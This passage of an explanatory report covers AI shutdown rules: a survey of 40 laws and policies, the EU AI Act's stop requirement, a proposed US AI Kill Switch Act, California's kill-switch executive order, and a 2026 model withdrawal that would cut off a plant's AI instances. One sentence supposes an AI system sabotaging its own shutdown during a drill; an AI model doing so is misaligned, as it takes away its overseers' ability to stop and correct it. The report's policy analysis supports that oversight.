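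Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, including some laws not yet in force. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, concern a system in operation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure that brings them to a safe state. The provider has to document this before the system goes on sale, but no public authority has the power to use the button. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

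In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the government would verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical data. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

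The bill does not require regular drills, so the first independent check could come after a real emergency. It also defines a reportable incident as one that happens outside structured testing, and that definition would not require a company to report an AI system that sabotaged its shutdown during a drill.

The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to Congress's official record, and the commentator Goryachev reports that it went to the House Committee on Homeland Security. In August, its co-author said that Congress needed to pass it that year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" for AI systems. IT Brew describes both bills as proposals, not laws.

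California's plan comes closer to regular proof tests. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to develop recommendations for stronger AI laws. The recommendations include a kill switch for the most advanced models, which an independent organisation would continually verify works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four experts who will advise on the work.

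California Governor Newsom's executive order does not itself require companies to install a kill switch. Officials and experts had until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. They also had to define "kill switch", which Newsom said means different things to different people, according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. An independent organisation can verify a switch only if the rules specify what must stop, how quickly, and who measures it.

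These American measures deal with the companies that develop or supply advanced models, so none of them would test the dosing valve. They could still affect the plant if it rents its instances. *The Law of Stop* recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored full access only on 1 July. A plant running five instances of one of these models would have lost all five at once. Its operators should also practise losing the provider without warning, and check that the valve closes or the simple backup controller takes over.
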